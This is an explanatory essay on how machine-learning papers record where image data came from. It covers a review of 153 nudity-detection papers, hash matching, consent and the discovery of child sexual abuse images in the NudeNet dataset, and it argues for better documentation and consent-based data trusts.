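# How machine-learning papers report where their data came from, and what harm stays hidden when they do not

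## What a source record is and why it matters for finding abuse

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or recordings, from which a program learns a task. Its provenance is the record of where the data came from, who collected it and how, and what people have done to it since. Machine-learning researchers have often kept this record carelessly. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how the field builds and uses datasets, borrows the phrase "laissez-faire" to describe this habit and contrasts it with the deliberate curation of data in other disciplines.

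Many gaps in provenance only make a result hard to reproduce. They matter more when the data shows people, and most when some of the images record sexual abuse or are intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Such images have turned up in datasets that researchers had reused for years. An outsider who suspects a problem can't realistically look through a million images, and may have no legal right to hold any that show child sexual abuse. Most practical checks therefore start with where the images came from.

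### How people make a dataset and copy it

To collect pictures, some teams photograph volunteers. Others scrape them, which means collecting them from websites automatically, usually without asking the people in them. A script then removes broken files, duplicates and very small pictures, and often resizes the rest to a standard format. Next, workers or another program label each picture so that the model has correct answers to learn from. The team trains the model on the labeled pictures, publishes a paper, and may release the dataset, either as files or as a list of links from which others can download the files.

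At several of these steps, new people see the picture. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed computer-science papers that used real nude images and found that researchers spread the images by giving them to labellers, printing samples in papers and releasing the dataset.

A team has little control over a dataset after releasing it. Other researchers filter, relabel, extend or merge the original to make derivative datasets. People also share models trained on the data, and someone who installs a nudity detector may never see any of the pictures it was trained on.

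A merged dataset can keep a record of its sources. *A Datalake for Data-driven Social Science Research* (2025) describes a system that logs provenance at every step. In its example, a user gathers tables on family planning, internet access and employment from the World Bank's website and possibly others, merges them, processes the result and draws a chart. Because the system keeps each intermediate step, a reader can trace the chart back to the original tables. Makers of image datasets have often kept poorer records. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising research on retracted datasets, notes that users ignore the warnings attached to a dataset and that derived versions lose its documentation.

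### Where the record sits and how it disappears

A team can write down its sources in at least five places, and each has its own way of failing.

- In the paper, authors describe their sources in a paragraph or a phrase. The text stops changing at publication, and it stays behind when someone passes on the files.
- A datasheet is a document that answers a fixed list of questions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) includes in its outline of that list how the team acquired the data and whether the people involved knew about it. Authors can skip questions, and whoever makes a derivative dataset can leave the datasheet out.
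- A dataset card is the description page on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Someone who uploads a copy under another name can leave the new page nearly blank.
- A metadata file, in a machine-readable format such as Croissant, sits beside the data. Software can check that the authors filled in the fields, though not that they filled them in truthfully.
- A per-item link gives the web address of each picture. This is the most detailed record and probably the easiest to destroy, since a script that saves pictures as numbered files discards the addresses unless its author thought to keep them.

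Even a complete record becomes less useful over time. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes how download links break, hosting expires and documentation goes out of date, especially once the students who built a dataset graduate. The paper is about self-driving cars, but its explanation isn't specific to them. Broken links can also hide abuse. If a site took a picture down because it was abusive, an auditor who follows the link finds nothing, while everyone who downloaded the dataset earlier still has the picture. The address is still worth keeping, because an auditor can compare it with a list of addresses known to have carried abuse.

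### What counts as abuse, and what consent covers

Image-based sexual abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without their consent. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, and 22.6% reported at least one such experience. The definition includes pictures that the subject made willingly but someone else passed on without consent. *Did They F\*\*\*ing Consent to That?* (Qin, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) studied this form of abuse through interviews with 52 people who share intimate images. A stranger who sees one of these pictures cannot tell from the image that it was shared without consent.

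Sometimes the only evidence that an image is being used for abuse is where it was posted. Tech Policy Press' *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws* describes a British woman whose stalker posted her ordinary selfies on pornographic websites and invited comments from the men there. The article criticizes the usual definition of image-based abuse for excluding her case because none of the pictures was intimate. If a scraper saves such pictures without their web addresses, they look like any other selfies in the dataset.

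Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a separate category, and consent has no bearing on it. *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (Greijer and Doek, 2025) recommends the term over "child pornography" partly because the older phrase can suggest that the child agreed. It uses "abuse material" for depictions of sexual abuse and images that focus on a child's genitals, and "exploitation material" for the wider range of sexualised content involving children. Some organisations combine the two as CSAEM. The UN Convention against Cybercrime sets the age limit at 18 and allows states to include written and audio content as well as images.

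For adults, whether a use of their data is abusive depends almost entirely on what they agreed to. Research ethics sets a fairly demanding standard, informed consent, which requires that people learn how a project will use and distribute their data and then agree voluntarily. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) applies that standard to an exhibition that displayed pictures from three face datasets. The people in those pictures had given informed consent to research, under the supervision of ethics committees, and the terms of all three datasets forbade redistribution. The paper argues that the exhibitors should have asked them again, because consent to research did not extend to public display.

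Someone who posts a picture for friends, or for paying subscribers, has agreed to that audience. Adding the picture to a research dataset exposes it to people the poster has never heard of, for a purpose nobody mentioned, and deleting the original post does not remove the copies. Cintaqia and colleagues therefore count scraped nude images as collected without consent, even if the subject made and posted them freely.

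A Creative Commons licence is permission from the copyright holder, often the photographer, to copy a work, and the person in the photograph may have had no say in it. Researchers sometimes defend their use of pictures by saying that the pictures carried an open licence, or that copyright law permits the copying. *Large image datasets* (2020) calls using Creative Commons licences in this way a loophole, and that seems right.

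### One dataset, described two ways

Suppose a team builds a dataset for training a nudity filter. (The dataset is invented, and so are its numbers.) The team might describe it like this:

> We collected 40,000 images of people from the internet.

Or like this, with the real name of each site filled in:

> Between 3 and 28 March 2021 we collected 40,000 images of people: 22,000 from a photo-sharing site with registered accounts, 11,000 from a commercial adult site that checks performers' ages, and 7,000 from a message board with anonymous uploads. We took every image that users had tagged as showing a person, then removed exact duplicates and files under 256 pixels wide. An accompanying file lists the page address and download date of each image.

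The images are identical in both cases. What differs is how much an outsider can do about them.

With the full description, a reader can judge the risk from the kind of site before opening any files. The 7,000 images from the anonymous board deserve attention first, because nobody there checked who uploaded them, what they showed, or who was in them. This is only a judgement of likelihood, since many of them may be harmless and the adult site's checks may have failed.

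The reader can also compare the page addresses with lists of addresses known to have carried abuse, and pass suspicious ones to an organisation with the legal authority to look at them. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability, and this approach avoids that risk. Published links made possible an outside audit of LAION-5B, a very large image dataset.

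With the site names and dates, a reader can look up the terms in force in March 2021 and see what users had agreed to when they posted. The names and dates also give people who used those sites that month some reason to suspect that they are in the dataset. Someone who finds the address of her own page in the accompanying file can ask the dataset's makers, and anyone hosting a copy, to remove that exact item. If the makers of derivative datasets have kept the addresses, anyone can compare the lists to see which copies still include her picture.

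The vague description makes almost none of this possible. Someone who already holds the files can still compute their fingerprints and compare those with a list, and can look at the pictures where the law allows it, but cannot do anything that depends on knowing where the files came from.

A serious objection to publishing full records is that a list of links to abusive pictures helps people who want such pictures. Cintaqia and colleagues withheld links to most of the public datasets they found because of this risk. A reasonable compromise might be to publish site names, dates and selection rules, and to give the per-item links only to vetted auditors. That would protect the people in the pictures somewhat better, but make it harder for them to find their own pictures.

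### How hash matching works

These fingerprints are hashes, short strings of characters that a program computes from files. Hash matching compares a file's hash with the hashes of known abuse images, so nobody has to view the file. Two kinds of hash are in use.

Two identical files always have the same cryptographic hash, but the smallest difference between files gives completely different hashes. *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, gives the example of altering one pixel. A match is therefore very strong evidence, but the method misses cropped or re-saved copies. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of matching software from Facebook, notes that people typically make slight changes to abuse material as they share it. Dataset makers also alter images, for innocent reasons. If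 a team resizes every picture to a standard format, every cryptographic hash changes, and a search for exact matches will probably find nothing, even if the dataset contains abuse material.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator, works through a simplified version:

1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it.
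2. Divide it into a grid of five by five squares.
3. Average the brightness within each square.
4. Write 1 for a square brighter than the average of all the squares, and 0 for a darker one.
5. Join the digits into a single string, in Ofcom's example 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

To compare two pictures, the program counts the places where their strings differ, written *d*(*h*, *h*′). It reports a match when *d*(*h*, *h*′) ≤ *ε* for some hash *h*′ on the list, where *ε* is the largest count the operator will accept. If someone adds a dark logo to the bottom right corner of Ofcom's picture and the last digit flips from 1 to 0, the strings differ in one place out of 25, so with *ε* = 2 the program still finds the copy. Working systems use longer strings and more sophisticated calculations, but many follow this pattern.

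A higher *ε* catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Ofcom gives an example of two unrelated, unedited photographs that produce the same hash. Someone therefore has to review at least some of the matches.

The main limit of hash matching is that it finds only images already on a list. At the IWF, a person assesses every image before its hash is added, and *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, 317,101 of them added that year. A second photograph of the same child from another angle has an unrelated hash, so matching the first doesn't reveal the second. With a source record, an auditor who finds one known image can examine everything else the scraper took from the same page, including images that hash matching would miss. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection states in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in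 dataset* that its review of one research dataset did not include a search for previously unknown material, so its count is best read as a minimum.

A university team may also be unable to get access to the lists. Private organisations run most of them, according to Ofcom, and may charge for access or set conditions.

Coverage is probably much thinner for intimate images of adults. The StopNCII list contains hashes only of material that victims know about and choose to submit. Umbach and colleagues found that 30.9% of those who had experienced image-based sexual abuse had neither reported it nor told anyone, and Qin and colleagues point out that some people never learn that a picture of them is circulating. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) gathered adult sexual images from the internet, ran detection software from the child-protection organisation Thorn over them and removed everything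 flagged as possible CSAM. The paper acknowledges that intimate images of adults who never consented may still be in the set.

### Three claims that people confuse

Critics and defenders of a dataset often misunderstand each other because they treat three claims as one: that the paper does not report where the pictures came from, that the people in them did not consent, and that the pictures are abusive. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

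A reader can tell that a source is unreported just by reading the paper and its documentation, but this proves little about how the team obtained the pictures. The team may have photographed paid volunteers, with signed consent forms, and not reported it.

Showing that consent is absent requires some knowledge of how the team got the pictures. A paper that doesn't mention consent isn't proof that there was none, though a statement that the team scraped the pictures comes close. Good documentation doesn't establish consent either, since a team can list the address of every holiday photograph it took from a photo-sharing site without having asked anyone. Those photographs are research data collected without consent, but they aren't abuse images.

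To establish that content is abusive, an investigator needs a match with a known image, a trained assessor's judgement, or knowledge of where the picture came from and who is in it. Even experts often cannot tell just by looking. In 2025, IWF assessors reviewed more than 600,000 images and videos from a British police database, and in many cases the material fell short of the criminal threshold or they could not be completely certain that it showed a child. The IWF has since begun to grade some lawful pictures as "exploitative", including ones it can link to known abuse of the same child through victim identification, metadata or distribution patterns.

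With intimate pictures of adults, the questions of consent and abuse are much more closely linked. If image-based sexual abuse includes sharing an intimate image without consent, and consent to a post doesn't cover a dataset, then a team that releases scraped nude pictures is itself committing abuse, even if every subject posted willingly. Cintaqia and colleagues draw that conclusion. Someone who thinks a public post licenses any later use will reject it, but would still need to know where a picture came from to show that its subject posted it.

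## How 153 papers on nudity detection reported their images

For about thirty years, researchers have been writing programs that recognise nude pictures. *Identifying nude pictures* (1996) reports a test on 565 images of naked people and 4,289 other images, and its abstract describes the first group as "mostly obtained from the Internet". Social media companies now use such programs to screen uploads, makers of image generators use them to block sexual output, and police use them to sort through seized disks. Building or testing these programs requires nude pictures, which researchers typically still take from the internet.

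Cintaqia and colleagues reviewed 153 papers on nudity detection to see where the images came from and what the researchers did with them. They published the results in 2025, first in October as a short paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and then as a position paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

### How the team chose and read the papers

McDonald, Qin and colleagues began with a keyword search. Their slides for a 2024 workshop, *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*, list six search phrases and the number of papers each one found. Four of the phrases describe nude, adult or pornographic images or ways of detecting them, one concerns safety filters, and one is the name of NudeNet, a dataset and detector that many researchers use. Each phrase found between 76 and 899 papers, for a total of 2,048, though a paper that matched two phrases presumably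 counts twice. The slides then give a figure of 364 papers. The work was unfinished at that point. The workshop abstract, *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research* by Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues, offers initial results and questions for researchers to consider before they collect data.

By 2025 the set had shrunk to 153 papers. To stay in, a paper had to have appeared at a computer-science venue and used a dataset containing real nude images, not just generated ones. Members of the team then read each paper and answered questions about it. Some answers were numbers, such as how many nude images the authors had collected. Others described how the authors framed their work and treated the images.

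These rules exclude work that companies never published and papers in medical and legal journals. They probably also exclude most general-purpose image datasets that happen to contain nude pictures, because a paper about recognising furniture and dogs wouldn't match any of the search phrases. So the 153 papers can't show how common nude images are in machine learning as a whole, but they do show how researchers behaved when they knew they were handling such images. One would expect those researchers to be more careful than most.

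### What the papers reported

The AIES paper gives most of its findings as fractions, so most of the numbers of papers below are approximate.

| Finding | Share | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Built a new dataset | almost two-thirds of 153 | about 100 |
| Built a new dataset and named no source | a fifth of those | about 20 |
| Printed nude images as examples | more than half of 153 | at least 77 |
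| Described a need for manual labelling | a quarter of 153 | about 38 |
| Released a new dataset of nude images | given as a count | 5 |
| Discussed whether the people pictured had consented | none of 153 | 0 |

*Responsible AI & Unlearning*, an attendee's notes on the NeurIPS session, puts the total number of nude images at over 8 million and dates most of the papers to the last five years. The notes get the speaker's name wrong, so the figures may be wrong too.

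About 80 of the teams that built a dataset named some kind of source. These included Reddit, Google, "public social networks" and an anonymous message board, all places where nonconsensual intimate images often circulate. Using such a site doesn't prove that a team collected abusive pictures, but some teams set out to collect them. Some researchers took images from Reddit communities whose names referred to sexual violence and which Reddit has since banned. Another paper used pictures it described as coming from "hidden or self cameras". People filmed by a hidden camera didn't agree to be filmed, let alone to have the pictures used in research. A few papers had selection criteria loose enough to include pictures of minors.

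The remaining 50 or so papers presumably used datasets that other people had made. To learn where those images came from, a reader has to find each dataset's documentation, if any exists.

Researchers most often passed the images on by printing them in their papers. More than half of the papers, including some at leading venues, printed nude pictures as examples, sometimes with the person's face uncensored. Once a picture is in a paper, copies of it remain in the publisher's library, in university repositories and on the computers of everyone who downloaded the file. A woman who finds a picture of herself on a website can ask the website to remove it, but she is unlikely to look for it in conference proceedings. Redmiles, in *Defense-in-Depth Against Image Based Sexual Abuse*, quotes a support organisation that says victims in crisis most want the images taken down and rarely ask first for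 a lawyer, the police or a therapist.

Labelling exposes the pictures to fewer people, but those people look at them much more closely. Some labellers had to mark the centre of each person's genitals or breasts, or say which sexual act a picture showed. *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024), in a survey of existing pornography datasets, describes annotators tracing outlines around sexual organs. Cintaqia and colleagues found the papers unclear about whether the labellers were the authors, their students, or strangers hired through an online marketplace. The researchers also found no account of what stopped labellers from keeping copies.

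Only five teams, about one in twenty of those that built a dataset, released it, but a single release can spread thousands of pictures. In most fields of machine learning, other researchers would praise a team for sharing its data. The review suggests that the same habits explain much of what it found, since researchers handled nude images in virtually the same way as any other data. Most papers didn't describe any protection against leaks or any plan to delete the pictures.

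### What a missing source leaves unknown

About 20 of the roughly 100 papers that introduce a new dataset name no source for their images, so nobody can tell whether those datasets include pictures from sites where nonconsensual images circulate. If 40 of the other 80 named such a site (an invented figure), the share across all the new datasets would be somewhere between 40% and 60%. Rereading the papers wouldn't narrow that range. Someone would have to ask the teams, and for the older papers, the student who ran the scraper has probably moved on.

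The uncertainty is larger than this, because some of the named sources are too vague to help an auditor much. Google's image search shows pictures from other people's websites, so a team that names Google has recorded how it found the pictures but not which sites held them. Another description, "public social networks", doesn't identify the companies.

The papers with the most damaging entries in the review are also among the more informative about their sources. Cintaqia and colleagues could identify deliberate collection from abusive communities only because the papers reported it. If another team had used the same communities and written "images from the internet", the reviewers would have had nothing specific to object to. Readers who object only to disclosed sources give authors a reason to be vague. A conference can reduce that incentive by requiring every author to state where their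 data came from, as NeurIPS attempts with its 2026 rule on machine-readable source records, although an author can still make a false statement.

### How far the findings can be trusted

Cintaqia and colleagues could see only what researchers wrote, which isn't always what they did. Some teams may have encrypted the pictures, deleted them when the project ended, or taken their plans to an ethics board without reporting it. Conference papers have page limits, and details about storage are easy to cut. Most papers describe no deletion plan, but that doesn't mean most teams still have the pictures.

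The findings on printed images and released datasets don't have this weakness. The reviewers could see the pictures on the page and that the datasets were public, and publishing this material is itself the conduct they object to. These findings are the review's firmest evidence for the claim that researchers have spread nude images of people who didn't agree to it.

None of the 153 papers mentions getting consent from the people pictured. That doesn't prove that no team asked, but page limits are a poor explanation for the omission in all 153. Getting signed consent from hundreds of nude subjects would be slow and expensive, and a team that had done it would have good reason to mention it. Teams that named a website as their source very likely didn't ask anyone. The uncertain cases are mainly the papers that name no source and some of those that reused older datasets.

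It is also hard for another team to check the review by reading the same 153 papers and seeing whether it would classify them the same way. A list of the papers would lead people to uncensored pictures, so Cintaqia and colleagues have taken steps to make the papers harder to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies people use to make fake intimate images, deals with the same risk by citing research and news reports about the abusive apps instead of linking to the apps. That works when somebody else has already described the source, but the review's evidence is the papers themselves.

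### What the authors want researchers and publishers to do

The 2024 slides set out five guidelines:

- Say in the paper that the data is sensitive and could cause harm.
- Leave example pictures out. Where readers need to see something, use a drawing or describe the picture in words.
- Don't redistribute the dataset, because doing so distributes intimate images without consent.
- Decide how to store the pictures, who may open them and when to delete them, and report this.
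- Consider whether the project is necessary at all. If the task is only to detect nudity, use a classifier that somebody has already trained.

Most of these guidelines take little time to follow. Leaving out a figure takes a few minutes, and writing a paragraph on storage and deletion takes perhaps an hour. The last guideline is harder than it looks, because a ready-made classifier was also trained on somebody's pictures. NudeNet is an obvious choice for such a project, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child sexual abuse images in the NudeNet dataset. Using an existing classifier does avoid collecting more pictures, but the researcher still relies on pictures that someone else scraped.

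In 2024 the team accepted that scraping would continue for the time being. The team wrote on one slide that "there is not a better solution right now" and added that researchers could do the work more carefully. In the NeurIPS paper, Cintaqia and colleagues argue instead that the machine-learning community should stop using nude images without consent.

Cintaqia and colleagues support that demand with two arguments. The first is that distributing such pictures is itself image-based sexual abuse. This covers printing the pictures, releasing them and handing them to labellers, but it doesn't obviously cover a team that scrapes them, trains a detector on a single locked computer, deletes everything and shows nobody. To extend the demand to that team, they need their second argument, that scraping nude images violates the subjects' rights whatever happens afterwards.

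A reader could accept the first argument and reject the second. They might think that a brief private use with a real public benefit is tolerable, as some medical research on old patient records is. But the comparison is a little generous to the scrapers, because hospitals usually know whose records they hold and have a committee to decide who may use them, while a team that has scraped an anonymous board doesn't know whose images it holds and has no such committee.

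Publishers have duties too, on this view. Many conferences already have codes of conduct and ethical guidelines, to which they could add rules on nude images. When the AIES paper came out, the team was reporting its findings to the sites that host the datasets and to publishers, including IEEE and ACM, the two main professional societies in computing. The team wants uncensored nude images and known abuse images removed from research repositories. A publisher could presumably black out the figures in papers it has already published and leave the text and results in place, so little of scientific value would be lost.

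### Whether detection research needs such pictures

The usual reply is that researchers have to train and test detection tools on real pictures because the tools have to work on real pictures. This argument has considerable merit. A detector that has seen only professional photographs may well miss a dim, tilted picture from a phone. Hash matching can't fill the gap because it misses new images. Better tools would also help people who need them. Redmiles quotes a victim-support organisation whose staff spend four to six hours every day searching for pictures, getting them removed and checking that they stay down.

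But the reply justifies much less than researchers have done. Training a detector doesn't require printing a stranger's face and body in a paper, or leaving out the name of the website the images came from. Someone who thinks scraping is unavoidable can still accept four of the five guidelines without giving up any accuracy. The only guideline in dispute is the one about whether the project is necessary.

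A nudity detector that needs realistic pictures doesn't necessarily need abusive ones. Its task is to find nudity, and if nobody can tell from an image that its subject didn't agree to share it, a program that sees only the image can't learn to tell either. A detector trained on pictures that people contributed willingly should learn what a naked body looks like about as well. Hidden-camera pictures may be an exception, because of their angles and poor lighting, and so may pictures of violence. Anyone defending the collection of those pictures would have to show that a detector trained without them misses more, which researchers could measure.

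Research on detecting child sexual abuse is a useful comparison because the law has largely settled who can access the images. Researchers generally can't collect them themselves. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a systematic review of the data used in this field, finds that researchers rely on datasets curated by law enforcement or on proxy datasets, which come from related tasks such as estimating a person's age.

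The police can give abuse images to a single research group. *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* mentions a Spanish group that used 5,000 abuse images from the Spanish police, along with more than a million images of adults. Other researchers can't get the dataset, so they can't repeat the experiment.

*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, 2024) describes an arrangement with Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline for reporting illegal material. The hotline keeps the images on an isolated server, where the researchers run their models and get back aggregate results, such as how often a model was right. The researchers may preview the legal images, but only hotline staff may see the illegal ones. A researcher who can't look at the images a model got wrong has trouble working out what caused the mistakes. The data was also unbalanced, with fewer than 50 images in one category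 and about 250 in another, so the team drew up its own set of categories.

Some researchers avoid using images. *Short Text Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Exploitation Material* (2020) trains a program on file names. Spanish police provided 90,000 names of abuse files from disks they had seized, and 37,648 distinct names remained after cleaning. The team took another 537,807 names, all of harmless files, from a public software library. It also trained a second program on about 2 million examples of full file paths, which include folder names. Neither program requires anyone to open a picture. The weakness is that a person can rename a file, or leave it with the number the camera gave it.

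The other option is to use a substitute image. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tests whether filtering can stop image generators from producing abuse material, using an ethical proxy in place of such material. The experiment still needed photographs of real children, so the team took eight pictures of three celebrity children from the children's social media profiles. It kept the names and pictures out of the paper, did the labelling itself and promised to delete the models it had personalised with the pictures. This is close to what the five guidelines ask for, but consent was still a problem. In the appendix, the team says it believed "at the time" that a public post showed the child's consent to the photograph being public, and that such pictures were appropriate for research. The wording suggests that the team has since had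 doubts.

Using generated people avoids part of this difficulty. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) test tools meant to stop people from using AI to undress someone in a photograph. They generated 648 pictures of clothed adults, three for every combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds, because they judged that the procedure could harm a real subject even with informed consent. To measure whether the edited pictures showed nudity, they used NudeNet's detector and a measure of exposed skin. Both the detector and the image model that drew the naked bodies were trained on pictures. Synthetic subjects therefore protect the people who would otherwise have been in the test, but the experiment still depends on real photographs that other people collected earlier.

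The comparison shows that researchers can do useful work on detection without collecting, printing or sharing the images, but not that they can do it equally well. Small categories and data that nobody else can use probably make detectors worse, or at least harder to evaluate. The field is also a poor model for record-keeping. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets* criticises it for concentrating on algorithm performance while neglecting the documentation, diversity and fairness of the data. Restricting access to the images doesn't justify this neglect, because a police force can withhold every image and still publish how many there are, which years they come from and how it chose them.

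Police custody doesn't solve the problem of consent either. It limits how many people see the seized pictures, but the children in them didn't agree to their use as training data. It should be possible to do better for adults, because researchers can ask them for consent.

### A data trust built on consent

Cintaqia and colleagues accept that some research may need real nude pictures. For such research they propose a data trust, in which trustees hold data and decide who may use it on behalf of the people it describes. The trust would contain nude and sexual images that people had contributed for research. Contributors would help govern it and could later withdraw their consent.

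The proposal leaves the details open, but such a trust might work as follows. Contributors would submit pictures and state which uses they allow, for example nudity detection but not image generation. A research team would apply, explaining what it wanted to learn and why an existing classifier wouldn't do, and a board that included contributors would decide. An approved team could work as Gutfeter's did, by sending its program to the trust's server and receiving only the totals. The trust would record who supplied each picture, when, and on what terms. That is a far better source record than any of the 153 papers appears to have had, and the trust could publish a summary without showing anyone the pictures.

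It is hard to say whether enough people would contribute. Volunteers might be younger than the general population or come mostly from a few countries, and a detector trained on their pictures might then do worse on everyone else. Paying contributors would bring in more people, but it would also pressure those who need the money. The trust would have to check that each contributor is an adult and is the person in the picture, which means collecting identity documents from people with good reason to worry about leaks. All this would be expensive, while scraping is almost free. As long as conferences accept papers based on scraped pictures, few teams will have much reason to wait for a trust's approval.

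Withdrawal is the hardest part technically. The trust can delete a picture from its own server, but that doesn't remove the picture's influence on a detector already trained with it. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model. NeurIPS's *Responsible AI Research & Unlearning*, the description of the panel that discussed the review, includes another paper on how far such methods fall short of lawmakers' expectations in generative AI. The simplest alternative is to retrain the detector without the picture, but this costs money each time someone withdraws and doesn't affect copies of the old detector that other people have downloaded. A trust would need to explain this to contributors before they handed over any pictures.

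## Abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset for detecting nudity

NudeNet is a free program that finds nudity in pictures, and the collection of more than 700,000 images made to train it has the same name. Anyone could download the collection for about six years, starting in June 2019, from Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share large datasets. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's tipline for online child sexual abuse, announced that it had found images of such abuse in the collection.

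### What the documentation recorded about sources

The developer announced NudeNet in a short post that appears on Product Hunt's *Do you use NudeNet?* page. The post mentions two months spent "collecting and curating" a dataset and links to the code and the trained models, but doesn't say where the images came from. One person reviewing 700,000 images over 60 eight-hour days would have about two and a half seconds for each, even if they spent no time writing the software.

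C3P is more informative, though it names only kinds of source: social media, image hosting services and adult pornography websites.

Programmers now install the software from a package page, notai-tech's *NudeNet*. The page lists the 18 labels that the program can apply and the two available models. A column headed "trained based on" gives the general-purpose object detector that the developer started from. The page also gives a cryptographic hash for each release file, which lets users confirm that the file arrived unaltered. It doesn't describe the training images, so users can't tell from the page whose pictures were used to train the models.

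### How the abuse images came to light

404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how an app developer, Mark Russo, set off the discovery. Russo was building a program to detect sexual images on a user's own device. To get test pictures, he unzipped NudeNet into his Google Drive, believing it held only adult content. Google's automated checks flagged the upload, and on 31 July 2025 he lost his email of 14 years and the services his apps ran on. He appealed, explaining where the images came from, but Google turned him down twice. It restored his account only after a reporter asked about it, and then acknowledged that its review should have recognised the upload as non-malicious.

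Russo also reported the dataset to C3P and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. As far as 404 Media could establish, nobody else had made a report that led to an investigation. A storage company's routine scan found what researchers had missed in six years of using the dataset, which suggests that the images went undetected mainly because nobody had run a check.

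C3P examined the collection with image-matching software and manual review. It found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that it knows or suspects to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful material of minors. More than 120 show identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. C3P also counted nearly 70 sexualised images of children who had not reached puberty, or appeared not to have, and over 130 of older children. It doesn't explain how much these groups overlap.

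Press coverage was imprecise about some of the numbers. Taylor (2025), in *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images*, reported 120 victims, but C3P had counted images, and one child may appear in many of them. Maiberg (2025), in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, included the nearly 70 images of younger children in the 120, while C3P lists them separately.

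The count is a minimum, because C3P looked only for material it had already encountered. If a sixteen-year-old sent someone a picture, and that person posted it on an image host and nobody reported it, the review would probably have missed it. NudeNet drew on the kinds of site where one would expect to find such pictures.

The count of 680 could also be too high, because it includes images that C3P only suspects are abuse material. A fuller investigation might show that a few of these depict adults or fall short of the criminal threshold. The 120 images of known victims are the most certain part of the count, because they don't depend on guessing a stranger's age.

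### How a trained classifier reached other papers

C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model, which leaves at least eight that presumably only cited NudeNet. If the 50 were typical, about 65 of the 250 works used the images and about 145 used the classifier. These last two figures are rough guesses, because C3P calls its review non-exhaustive and doesn't explain how it chose the 50.

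Tracing this kind of use is hard. McDonald and colleagues searched for the word "NudeNet" in 2024 and found 76 papers, less than a third of the number C3P found a year later. New papers may explain some of the difference, and different search methods probably explain some of it too.

A classifier can travel without its images because of how training works. The program starts with a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its guesses. It looks at a labelled picture, guesses, and measures its error *L*. It then adjusts the weights slightly:

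*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*

*w* stands for the weights, ∇*L* is the direction of change that would increase the error fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Subtracting moves the weights the other way, towards a smaller error. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times and with several pictures at once, so the small adjustments from each picture mix with those from all the others. After training, the program needs only the weights. The NudeNet package, including its default model, is a 10.6-megabyte download.

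Nobody can open that file and see a child. The program takes in a picture and returns labels, confidence scores and the positions of body parts. An extra 680 images among 700,000 probably made very little difference to its accuracy. But the later papers still depend on the collection, because their tool works as a result of somebody gathering those pictures.

Much of the recent work that depends on NudeNet is about safety. Researchers who try to stop image generators from drawing naked people use NudeNet to count their failures. *ScaleErasure* (2026) ran a generator on I2P, a set of text prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate pictures. NudeNet detected 1,042 exposed body parts, 485 of them armpits, in the unmodified generator's output, and 182 after the paper's method was applied. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) used the same kind of count on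 4,703 prompts, ignoring any detection with a confidence below 0.75.

A paper that uses NudeNet to score generated pictures can have a complete data section with no information about NudeNet's own images, because the experiment's data consists of prompts and generated pictures. NudeNet belongs in the description of the measurements. *SHIFT* (2026) documents it there with some care, giving the version (3.4.2), the detector (the bundled 320n) and the confidence threshold (0.6). These details matter because a different threshold gives a different score. A reader who looks them up will find notai-tech's package page, which gives no training images.

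Without this record, it is also unclear whether these 2026 papers depend on the abuse images at all. C3P examined a collection that went online in 2019. The current 320n detector starts from YOLOv8, an object detector that Ultralytics released in 2023, so it can't be the original model. The developer may have trained it on all or some of the same 700,000 images, or on different ones. One sentence on the package page saying which images were used would settle this, and might show that many of the papers don't depend on the abuse images.

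### The advice to use an existing classifier

McDonald and colleagues advise using a pretrained classifier instead of collecting images, and C3P's sample partly supports this advice. The 29 projects that relied on the classifier did not need to hold any abuse images, while the 13 that used the dataset handled a collection that contained them. But the advice also leads people to whichever tool is free and popular, regardless of where its training images came from.

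Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor who developed the image-matching system PhotoDNA, told Maiberg that the victims had almost certainly not consented to the distribution of these images or to their use in training. He added, "Even if the ends are noble, they don't justify the means in this case." That is a strong objection to making the dataset, but it applies less obviously to someone who installs the finished classifier years later, copies none of the pictures, and perhaps uses the program to keep abuse off a website. The case against continuing to use the classifier is more indirect, because it rests on the concern that if everyone does so, its developer has little reason to fix it and later developers have little reason to check their training images.

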